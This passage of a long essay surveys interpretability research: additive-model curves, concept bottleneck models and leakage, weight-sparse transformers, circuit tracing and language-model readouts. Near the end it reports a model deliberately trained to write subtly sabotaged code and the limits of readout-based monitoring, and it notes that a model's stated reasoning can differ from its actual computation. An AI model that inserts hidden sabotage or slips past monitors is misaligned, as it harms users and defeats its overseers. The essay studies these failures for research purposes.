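Centring each curve on zero, as Caruana and colleagues did, removes this ambiguity, but it does not help when one input can be worked out from others. Suppose a hospital takes every patient's temperature twice and gets the same reading both times. For a certain fever, the two curves could add 0.6 and 0, or 0.3 and 0.3, or 1.0 and −0.4. The total is 0.6 each time, but in the last version the second reading seems to lower the patient's risk. A suppressor's weight is misleading for a related reason, since it too makes sense only together with another input.

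Real inputs are rarely identical, but a model can attribute an effect to the wrong input even when two are only similar. Zhang and colleagues simulated data in which the outcome depends directly on three inputs. One of these is roughly the square of a fourth input, which has no direct effect. Replacing that input with the fourth in the model raised the typical prediction error only from 0.528 to 0.539. An expert looking at the second model would see a strong curve for the fourth input, even though it has no direct effect, and no curve for the input it replaced.

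Hegselmann and colleagues encountered this problem with a scale that measures how conscious a patient is. Their model included both the total score and its components, each with its own graph, so a reader had to combine several graphs to see the effect of a single observation.

Zhang and colleagues suggest giving experts several good models instead of one, and letting them use their knowledge of causes to choose between the inputs. With the Florida data, this would have revealed the disagreement about race immediately. But experts would also have more graphs to read, about 280 for five versions of the pneumonia model, and the Münster doctors could not agree about a set of eight.

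### Replacing heat maps with conditional curves

Pair terms create a further problem, which a formula from Zhang and colleagues illustrates:

output = (the smaller of a and b) − 0.1 × a − 0.1 × b

The separate curves for a and b both slope downwards. But if a and b each rise by 1, the output rises by 0.8, because the pair term adds 1 and the two curves together subtract only 0.2. A reader who looked only at the curves would wrongly expect the output to fall.

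*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) replaces the heat maps with extra curves that apply under stated conditions. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m., the working-day curve adds 246 rentals to the prediction, while the day-off curve subtracts 122. Each condition is a short "if" clause, so this design restores some of the sentence form that curves alone lack.

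The researchers asked 25 people how the predicted rentals would change with the hour. The participants answered 54% of the questions correctly with the conditional curves and 34% with the heat maps. They were not doctors, and their experience of machine learning ranged from none to expert. The researchers did not balance the order of the two formats, so practice may account for some of the difference.

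The Münster doctors, by contrast, did about as well with heat maps as with curves. They answered questions about one graph at a time, whereas the bicycle questions made people combine a curve with several maps. The doctors' 83% is therefore evidence only that they could read single graphs, which is a different skill from predicting what the whole model will do.

The conditional curves were also less accurate than a model with pair terms on 11 of 24 datasets, and more accurate on only one, though they were never less accurate than single curves. Any of these models would be harder to read with more than two possible outcomes, according to the 2025 review. With three possible diagnoses, each input needs a curve for each diagnosis, and a rising curve no longer guarantees a rising probability, because the curve for another diagnosis may rise faster.

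### Curves described in prose

A language model can put the graphs into words. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) report that language models can describe additive models, answer questions about them and find faults in them. They released a program that connects the two kinds of model and say it can improve how domain experts work with additive models.

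This could help with the number of graphs, since a doctor could ask which of the 56 conflict with medical knowledge and then look at those. She can also check each description against its curve, which is not possible when a language model explains a black box. But what a language model can write about a curve doesn't show what a doctor learns by reading it, and measuring that takes questions like those asked in Münster. A language model could also easily write a fluent explanation of the jump at age 67 by retirement, as Caruana and colleagues did, but the doctor would still need a second sample of patients to find out whether the jump was real.

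## Image networks built around concepts that experts name

An additive model works for doctors partly because its inputs, such as age and temperature, already mean something to them, whereas the individual pixels of an image do not. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses knee X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels, and radiologists have no names for the 262,144 individual brightness values in each image.

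Koh and colleagues' remedy was to have a large neural network find things that radiologists have names for, such as bone spurs, and have a small model calculate the answer from those findings alone. The layer between the two, called the concept bottleneck, has one unit for each named concept.

### From image to findings to answer

The whole model is one function inside another:

prediction = f(g(x))

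Here x is the image, g is the large network that turns it into concept scores, and f is the small model that turns the scores into an answer. People must label the training images with the concepts as well as the correct answers, but new images need no labels.

Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. The first was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 X-ray records and ten findings that radiologists rely on for this grade, including bone spurs, a narrowed joint space and hardened bone. The second was to tell apart 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no traits such as whether the wing is black.

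They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- **Independent:** g learns to find the concepts in images, while f learns from the concept labels that people supplied. The parts first work together on new images.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores, mistakes included.
- **Joint:** both learn at once, and the program minimises the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. The designer chooses λ. A small λ lets the program distort the concepts if that improves the answers.

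| Model | Knee grade: root-mean-square error | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knees, but it lowered accuracy on birds by between 2 and 7 percentage points. Knees were a favourable case because the ten findings nearly determine the grade. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) calculated the grade from the radiologists' own findings and got an error of only 0.16. The bottleneck would probably reduce accuracy more for a disease without an agreed list of signs.

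Concepts also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues trained the models on images that placed each bird species on its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%.

Only f becomes readable, and only in some models. In the bird model, f is linear, with 112 weights for each species, so a birdwatcher can look up which traits count towards identifying a bird as a crow. In the knee model, f is itself a small neural network with about 3,150 parameters. Its ten inputs have names, but nobody could follow the arithmetic that turns them into a grade.

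The millions of parameters in g are still a black box because they are so complex. But a radiologist can check g's results by looking at the X-ray to see whether there is a bone spur. An ordinary network outputs only a grade for her to agree or disagree with.

### Correcting one finding

Suppose a simpler knee model used three findings, each scored from 0 to 3, with these invented weights:

grade = 0.7 × narrowing + 0.3 × spurs + 0.2 × hardened bone

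For one patient, g gives a score of 1 for narrowing, 3 for spurs and 0 for hardened bone. The sum is 0.7 + 0.9 + 0, or 1.6, which rounds to grade 2. The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image. She changes the 3 to 0, the sum drops to 0.7, and the patient gets grade 1.

Her correction changes the result for this patient but leaves both g and the weights as they were, so a similar flaw in a later X-ray will produce the same mistake. Redrawing the asthma graph in the pneumonia model, by contrast, changed the prediction for every patient with asthma. Koh and colleagues left open how a model might learn from corrections like hers.

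To simulate an expert's corrections, a program replaced the model's scores for the findings with the stored labels, starting with the findings whose correction had helped most on a separate set of X-rays. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Radiologists had supplied the labels, but none used the model, so it is unknown how often they would have noticed a wrong score or introduced a new mistake.

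Corrections helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced the small network in the knee model with a linear f, although accuracy before correction was similar. They could not explain why the more readable version benefited less from an expert's help.

An expert can also correct only the concepts that have a unit in the network. The X-ray records covered 18 findings, but Koh and colleagues dropped eight, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the images. A radiologist who spots a cyst therefore cannot enter it, even though an expert might be most valuable for spotting rare signs.

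Later medical studies have mostly used simulation. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), researchers used a program to correct wrong concepts in a model that diagnoses cancer from images. The program was told in advance which concepts were wrong. The corrections raised the AUC by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The researchers left trials with radiologists for future work.

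Two dermatologists chose the concepts for *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, using standard terms such as "plaque" and "scale". The model identified 91% of the concepts correctly. It gave the right final answer for 88% of images in general but only 70% of those in the study, so the participants had mistakes to find.

### Units that hold more than their names

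Besides describing spurs, the number in "spurs: 3" may carry other information that helps f, a problem researchers call leakage. A radiologist who reads the number assumes that it describes only spurs.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated it with handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit was odd or even, and the only two concepts were "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?". The researchers then removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true answer to both questions was always "no", so f should have done no better than a coin toss, but it was right 69% of the time.

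This happens because g outputs a probability rather than a yes or no, and some digits look more like a 4 than others. In an invented example, g might give a handwritten 9 a 0.20 probability of being a 4, a 7 a probability of 0.08, and a 2 or an 8 only 0.01. All four are confident rejections, but f can learn to output "odd" whenever the probability is above 0.05, so someone reading the model would conclude that resembling a 4 makes a number odd.

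This happened with sequential training, in which g learned its concepts without being trained on the task. Joint training also rewards leakage. Margeloiu and colleagues trained knee models with a single finding in the bottleneck. For one finding, a model given the radiologists' true labels had an error of 0.80. The jointly trained model, which supposedly used the same finding, had an error of 0.44, close to the 0.42 achieved with all ten findings. Its one unit must have carried a lot of information about the severity of the arthritis besides the finding it was named after.

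Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues invented a task in which the answer was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated facts were true, and gave the model units for only two of them. Perfect knowledge of those two facts allows an AUC of 0.875, but the jointly trained model reached 0.999 by encoding information about the third fact in the units for the other two. An expert who saw two correctly named concepts and an almost perfect result would have no sign that a concept was missing.

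Correcting a leaking unit is also risky, because an expert who overwrites its score deletes the hidden information too. Koh and colleagues saw this in a knee model trained with a very small λ, where replacing the model's scores with the true findings made its grades slightly worse.

Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only safe option, because f learns from human labels and so cannot learn to exploit information leaked through g's scores. On the bird task, independent training gave 24.0% wrong answers, compared with 19.9% for the joint model, though some of the joint model's advantage may have come from leakage.

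Another remedy is to round every score to yes or no before f receives it. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding lowered accuracy to about 50% on artificial tasks where the concepts were irrelevant, as it should. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), models that round their concepts by definition cannot leak. Mahinpei and colleagues were less confident, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a lot about an image. Rounding removes the trick with the digits, but high accuracy still doesn't prove that the concepts are the right ones.

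Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a unit can represent its concept accurately and still hold other information. The usual check compares a unit's scores with human labels, which tests only for accuracy. They add a penalty during training for anything a unit holds beyond its own concept.

Crowdworkers, not birdwatchers, labelled the traits for the bird model. They often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the traits that most workers had chosen for that species. This is a further weakness, because a network could recognise a crow as a whole and report black wings without examining the wings. Margeloiu and colleagues used methods that highlight the parts of a photo that most affect a unit. The unit for wing pattern responded to the entire bird, and the unit for leg colour did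 not respond to the leg. They caution that these methods may not suit such models.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found a similar problem using a different method. They trained simple classifiers to recognise the traits and compared their scores with those of a model that already recognised the species. The median score was 2.3% for traits and 65.9% for species. If a species is that much easier to learn than its wing pattern, a model probably doesn't infer the species from the pattern, even though its structure suggests it does.

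### How many concepts people can handle

112 units would be a lot to read even if each one meant exactly what its name implies. Ramaswamy and colleagues show an explanation of why a network labelled a photo "bedroom" that adds 4.2 for a bed, subtracts 1.5 for a coffee table, adds 1.3 for sky, and continues through 37 concepts. This explanation approximates a black box from outside, but like the last step of the bird model, it is a weighted sum of named concepts.

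They tested that form on 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person looked at ten photos and ticked which of the listed concepts were present. The screen turned the ticks into scores for four possible scenes, and the scene with the highest score was the prediction of the network's answer. Another group saw ten example photos for each scene instead of the concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per photo | Share of the concepts present that people recognised | Network's answer predicted correctly |
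|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photos | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

All the explanations helped people do better than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. But people who worked through 32 concepts took four times as long as those who saw example photos and were less than four percentage points more accurate. Naming the parts of an image brought the explanation closer to how people talk about a bedroom, but it didn't make the network much easier to simulate.

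Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked people how many concepts they would like in an explanation, given that longer explanations matched the network more often. The most popular choice was 16, which 33% picked, and only 6% wanted 64. The researchers recommend keeping explanations below 32 concepts.

That limit is rough. It comes largely from preferences, and the accuracy of the predictions barely changed between 8 and 32 concepts. The participants also had to judge every concept on the list, whereas a radiologist could look at only the two or three that contributed most to a grade. She would also recognise the findings more reliably. She could probably manage ten findings from her own training, but 112 traits may be too many.

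### Language models that supply the concepts

*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) notes that labelling concepts takes extensive expert knowledge and labour, so some researchers now have language models provide the labels. Li and Huai's method measures how uncertain these labels are and accounts for that uncertainty during training.

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to text in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT, "as a replacement for the domain experts", for concepts that fit each possible answer. For negative reviews of restaurants and shops, one concept was "overpriced". Another program scored how closely each training text matched each concept, so no one had to label anything. The last step was linear and used 208 to 476 concepts, depending on the dataset.

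Accuracy was close to that of ordinary language models on film reviews, shop and restaurant reviews, news articles and encyclopedia entries. On the shop and restaurant reviews it was 98.1%, compared with 97.8% for the ordinary model, but it dropped to 93.1% without one training step. That step sets a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belongs to an incorrect answer. If a customer complains about the price but the review is positive overall, the training label for "overpriced" becomes 0. The unit therefore learns to detect complaints about price in negative reviews. This deliberately leaks the answer into the concept, which may account for part of the improvement.

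Sun and colleagues also removed the "overpriced" unit because people disagree about what is expensive. This changed the model's classification of 2,726 reviews from negative to positive, including one that praised the lobster tails but complained about the bill. Removing a unit is a repair to the model as a whole, like deleting a graph from an additive model, and people can understand it without programming skill. A separate language model found a complaint about price in 79% of the changed reviews. The other 21% suggest that the unit had also been responding to something else, unless the language model missed the complaints.

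Mechanical Turk workers read the texts that activated each unit most strongly and rated how well those texts matched the concept's name. The average rating was 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for an earlier method. These ratings measure whether the names are plausible. Nobody tested whether readers could predict the model's answers or find its mistakes, and no domain experts took part.

A bottleneck is harder to build for models that write text, because no list of concepts covers everything a sentence needs. Sun and colleagues added a layer of unnamed units beside the named ones and trained it to discard information about the named concepts. When they turned up the unit for sport, business or another topic in a news model, 85% of the texts were on that topic, compared with 52% without that training. These models had only 2 to 14 named concepts, taken from the categories in the data.

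The company Guide Labs went much further with *Steerling-8B* (2026), a language model with 8 billion parameters and about 33,000 named concepts. It also has about 100,000 unnamed concepts that it formed during training, and a remainder for whatever neither group captures. The last step is linear, so the contributions of these parts add up exactly to the score for each possible next piece of text. Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the total comes from concepts. That figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so we can't tell from it how much of the model's output a reader could trace to words she knows.

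A language model also named the 33,000 concepts, after a program had sorted millions of descriptive tags into groups. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a test of those names. Annotators saw the words most typical of the texts assigned to a concept and rated, from 1 to 5, how well various names fit those words. The language model's names averaged 3.98 and names written by other people averaged 3.50, while names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less.

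Guide Labs call the raters human annotators, not experts in the concepts' subjects. The test is good evidence that the names suit the texts, but a doctor reading an explanation of the model's output also needs to know that the unit behind a name responds to that concept and little else. Because of leakage, even a unit with the right name can respond to other things too.

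## Language models: reading billions of weights in human terms

Even if every named unit in Steerling-8B matched its name perfectly, nobody could read the whole model. Someone who looked at one weight per second without stopping would need about 12 days to get through a million weights and 250 years to get through Steerling-8B's 8 billion.

Researchers with access to a language model's internals can see every number that determines its output, so the model is a black box to them only because it is so complex. To read it, they would have to find a much shorter description that is still true and uses terms people know.

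### White-box models can also be too large

Lipton argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently readable, because their readability depends on their size. He wrote that people may disagree about how long someone could reasonably spend working through a model, but human capacity is so limited that their answers will differ by several orders of magnitude at most. A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough tree, can therefore be less transparent than a compact neural network.

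A model's form alone does not guarantee that an expert can understand it. The small network for antibiotic decisions contained seven numbers, while a linear model with a million inputs contains a million weights. At one multiplication a second, checking a single output of the linear model would take 12 days. The linear model has the more familiar form, but only the network is small enough for a doctor to work through.

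A doctor can still use a huge decision tree for one patient, because she follows only one path through it. But an ordinary language model uses nearly all its weights to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), so a reader who wants to understand one output can't simply ignore most of the model.

### Units that stand for several things

Large networks are hard to read even one unit at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that a typical unit responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. One likely reason is that a language model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for many concepts. Researchers call this superposition, and they call a pattern of activity that stands for one concept a feature.

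An invented network with two units can hold three features:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The text is in French | 1 | 0 |
| The text is about law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| The text asks a question | −0.5 | −0.87 |

When the network reads an English statement about law, its units take the values −0.5 and 0.87. To test for a feature, a later part of the network multiplies each unit's value by that feature's number in the table and adds the results. This gives 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1, for law and about −0.5 for each of the other two features, so only law comes out above 0.

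A French text about law produces the sum of the French and law rows, which sets the two units to 0.5 and 0.87. French and law now score 0.5 each and the question feature scores −1, so the test still identifies the right features. But in a French legal question, the three rows add up to 0 in both units, and the test detects none of the features. Sharing units therefore works well only if few features are present at a time, which is probably true of most text.

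Unit 1 alone has the same value, −0.5, for a legal statement and an everyday question in English, and no word describes what those have in common. Weights are no easier to interpret. A circuit is a small set of connected parts that carries out one identifiable job, and one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, according to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). Most units in a language model also have no name, unlike those in a concept bottleneck, where the danger was that a unit held more than its name implied.

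### Networks with most of their connections removed

People who try to read such networks can reasonably reply that superposition develops during training, so it may be possible to train a network without it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small language models that predict Python code. After each training step, their program kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the others to zero. It kept fewer weights as training went on, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. With so few connections per unit, a model can't easily spread a concept across many units.

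The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks that each require a choice between two continuations. For each task, another program switched off as many units as it could while the rest of the model still did the task well. It switched off a unit by freezing it at its average value, so that the unit no longer responded to the text.

In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text. Python accepts single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. Suppose the code so far contains an opening single quote followed by the word "hello". The circuit works like this:

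1. At the opening mark, one unit becomes positive, as it does for any quotation mark. A second unit is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so here it becomes negative.
2. After "hello", an attention head (a part that copies information from earlier positions in the text) uses the first unit to select the position of the opening mark.
3. The head copies the negative value of the second unit from that position, and this makes a single quote the most likely next token.

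The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A programmer would describe the job in much the same way: find the opening mark, see which kind it is, and use the same kind again. Nobody gave the model this procedure. The circuit is probably the best evidence that a neural network can follow steps like those of human reasoning and that people can read those steps.

Two further results support this reading. The model could still do a task when Gao and colleagues switched off everything except that task's circuit, but it did much worse when they switched off only the circuit. The circuits were, on average, about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

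### An error that the researchers predicted

Reading a circuit also helped the researchers find a mistake. A Python list opens and closes with square brackets, so a list inside another list needs two closing brackets at the end. To choose between one and two closing brackets, the model's circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and outputs two if the average is high enough.

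An average is a poor substitute for a count because it also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets average 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list, the model closed the list with one bracket too many. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the mistake on long lists.

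This is a more demanding use of a readable model than simulation, and it resembles how the designers of the apartment-price experiments found the flaw in their formula. The OpenAI researchers also knew the subject, since they write Python themselves, but unlike most domain experts, they were machine learning specialists too.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to read by hand because they looked simple, and each still took about a day's work. The parts of the quotation circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit used 9 of them. The six main parts of the bracket circuit alone had 283 connections. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace that circuit without knowing the task beforehand, and a clinician who wants to know what a model does with her patients may not know which tasks to ask about.

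### What sparseness costs

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Removing more weights from a model of a given size makes it easier to read but worse at predicting text. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both readability and prediction, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They say such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

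Rudin's view that readable models need not be less accurate was mainly about tabular data with meaningful variables. Readable language models have so far been much less accurate than opaque ones.

Later work suggests that the gain is real. Zero weights need no explanation, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in the ordinary models it used for comparison.

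In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues also used a sparse model to help interpret an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with a translation between their internal states at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to output a single quote. A similar experiment with colons at the end of a line had a weaker effect.

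### Translating an ordinary model into features

Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, leave the ordinary model as it is and translate its calculations into features. A language model alternates between attention, which moves information between positions, and a network that processes the information at each position. They trained a second network to imitate the processing steps, using features instead of the original units. Its training minimises

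error in imitating the original + penalty for active features

The penalty makes the network use only a few features at a time, which tends to give each one a clearer meaning. The largest versions had 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

Replacing the original processing steps with the features gives a "replacement model". For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts that the original got wrong or predicted with very high confidence, so the figure would probably be higher for everyday text. On the other half of the test prompts, an explanation based on the replacement model would be about a different output from the original's.

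To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction wherever the imitation differs from the original, and they fix the attention at its original values. The outputs then match exactly. The researchers acknowledge that the two models may still reach the output in different ways.

With these adjustments, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

contribution = activity of the first feature × weight between the two

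Each feature adds up the contributions it receives and becomes active if the total is high enough. For one prompt, the model is then a chain of weighted sums, and someone who can follow a medical point score can follow any single sum in it.

The graph for a short prompt can have millions of links, which makes it hard to read. A program typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth, losing 20% of the behaviour that the graph accounts for. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain. The researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a diagram of the groups. The diagram's boxes and arrows are easy to follow, but they summarise a reduced graph of a model that imitates the original.

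The summary can still be informative. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". In the graph, the words "plays" and "sport" activate features that make sports in general more likely answers, while the name activates features for basketball. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing each group of features separately in the original model. Suppressing either group strongly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other group, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

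Only about 25% of prompts yield "satisfying insight", according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of online notes on the method. Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one position to another but not why. In another example, the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" seems to have hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly through attention, where their method cannot detect it.

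### How a model adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues found a method that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add two numbers, which readers can compare with their own. When they gave the model the prompt "calc: 36+59=", it answered 95.

The graph has parallel paths, one of which deals only with the last digits. In that path, a feature for numbers ending in 6 and a feature for numbers ending in 9 together activate another feature, which works like a table entry that maps such pairs to a sum ending in 5. Other paths work with the approximate size of the numbers at different levels of precision and lead to features for a sum of about 92. The paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

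The researchers again tested the graph by interfering with the model. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the size estimate stayed mostly intact but the last digit changed, and the model answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 plus 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 9 instead, the model answered 91, although 6 plus 6 would suggest 92. They warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. When they suppressed the table entry for 6 and 9, the answer spread over a range of about five numbers, as expected from a rough estimate with no last digit.

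People can easily understand this method, and some may use something like it for mental arithmetic. Nothing in the paths above corresponds to carrying a 1, but when asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists whom Anthropic had invited to comment on a later paper, refer to this finding in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They write that the model's verbal report "has little to do with how it actually attained the result". They add that people also often invent explanations of their own behaviour, and that genuine human introspection is largely limited to slow, step-by-step reasoning. Lipton had similarly argued that people's explanations of their decisions probably don't reveal how their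 brains work but can still be useful.

A reader can use the schoolbook explanation to check that 95 is correct, but it doesn't help her find out when the model will be wrong. If she tested how reliably the model carries digits, she would be testing a step that the graph doesn't contain.

A language model's account of its own reasoning is closer to human speech than any other explanation in these cases. It uses familiar words in complete sentences and gives the steps in the order a teacher would. But it can be unrelated to the calculation that produced the answer. When a doctor typed WHY, MYCIN printed the rule it was using, so its explanation had to match what the program was doing. If a doctor asks a language model why it recommended a drug, the answer may read better than MYCIN's, but nothing ensures that it describes how the model produced the recommendation.

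### Words that a model is ready to output

Some of a language model's internal activity does correspond to words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of this activity that could lead a model to output a particular word, now or later. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model than the one in the addition example.

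At each layer, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers measured how a small change in that state alters the state at the last layer, from which the model calculates its next token, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in the last state ÷ small change in this state)

J is a large table with one such ratio for every pair of numbers. Multiplying the current state by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the readout. The averaging picks out activity that makes a word more likely across many contexts, not just in the current text.

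Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives the example of a model completing the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the readout partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" likewise changed the answers to separate questions about the capital, language, continent and currency. These changes show that the model uses the patterns for these words to calculate its answers, at least in these examples.

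### How much of the model the words cover

The readable patterns never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity. About 25 of these patterns were active at a time in the middle layers, and the readouts in roughly the first third of the layers were mostly noise.

That small share has a large effect on the model's answers in some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced its internal representation of the chosen item with that of another item. They split each representation into the part that the readable patterns capture, which was only 6% to 7% of it, and the rest. Replacing the readable part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they replaced the rest with the same strength of change.

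The researchers also tried removing the most active readable patterns. The model failed at nearly all questions that needed several unwritten steps, but its scores for classifying sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Its arithmetic suffered less when it could write out its working before answering, presumably because it had written down the intermediate results. Written reasoning can therefore be part of the calculation if it comes before the answer, but an explanation requested afterwards cannot have influenced the answer.

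Whether 10% is enough may depend on whether it contains the reasoning that an expert would want to check, and important information can stay outside it. In one experiment, the model continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length, which requires counting characters. It broke its lines in roughly the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Changing those numbers changed the answer to "65", but the same change had no effect on where the model broke its lines when it was only continuing the text.

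The model contained the information that controlled the line breaks, but a reader relying on the words would have missed it. This could matter in medicine, because classification was among the tasks the model could still do after the researchers removed the readable patterns. If a model sorts X-ray reports by urgency in a similarly automatic way, the readout may contain sensible medical words that had no influence on the result. Likewise, a radiologist who recognises an abnormal shadow at a glance may give sensible reasons that had no influence on the judgement.

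Even a relevant readout gives only a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues point out that "spider", "legs" and "eight" do not show how the three ideas are connected. For a medical question, the list might be "penicillin", "allergy" and "rash" (an invented example), and the doctor couldn't tell whether the model was representing this patient's allergy or penicillin's side effects in general. Concepts that don't correspond to a single token are even harder to read, and some readouts made no sense to the researchers.

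Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, contributed to the same *External commentary*. He reproduced the main findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, so they are unlikely to be peculiar to Anthropic's models. He was not convinced of every detail and expects the method to miss important things and raise false alarms. He thinks it will mostly be useful for suggesting hypotheses to investigate.

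Anthropic's own safety examples fit that description. In one, colleagues had trained a model to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, where its output looked unremarkable, the readout contained "secretly" and "fraud", while an unmodified model's readout did not. Someone who saw these words would have a good reason to examine the code. However, Anthropic already knew what this model had been trained to do, and it is harder to recognise which words matter when nobody knows what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues say that monitoring the readouts is not sufficient, since a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass these patterns, as the line breaks did.

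### Who names the parts

Experts chose the vocabulary of MYCIN and of some concept bottlenecks, but in circuit tracing, the model forms the features first and machine learning researchers then name them. To label a feature, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the texts that activate it, the tokens it makes more likely and the other features it connects to. They sometimes started from a label written by a program but generally found human-written labels more reliable.

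Some feature labels are accurate only for the prompt being studied. In the graph about basketball, the researchers grouped features under "Michael Jordan and other celebrities", including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. They put it in the group because it helped the model recognise him in that sentence. Someone who relied on that label to interpret the same feature in a business report would be misled.

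The main check is to change a feature and see whether the model responds as the label and the graph predict. Ameisen and colleagues found that the results generally agreed with their graphs, with some deviations. Gao and colleagues tested their descriptions of units in a similar way, and also checked whether a unit kept its meaning across all the training text. Some units did, but others responded to additional things. A label that merely sounds right can fail these checks, so they are stricter than the tests of Steerling's names, in which people judged whether a name suited a set of texts.

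Readouts made of vocabulary tokens don't need labels, because each pattern comes with its own word. The person reading the list still has to interpret it by deciding what "fake" or "threat" refers to.

These checks don't measure what a reader can do with the finished explanation. A graph could pass every test of its labels and still be too complicated for a doctor to use. To find out, researchers would have to give the graph to people who didn't help make it and ask them to predict the model's output for a new prompt. Hegselmann and colleagues did something similar when they asked doctors about the curves of an additive model.

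Critics doubt that the effort can succeed for large models. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called it a "misguided quest" in the title of a 2025 commentary, which *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) cites. Gao and colleagues, though much more hopeful, concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, better notation would not help. The examples of quotation marks and adding two numbers don't resolve this doubt, because people could already describe both tasks in a sentence or two.

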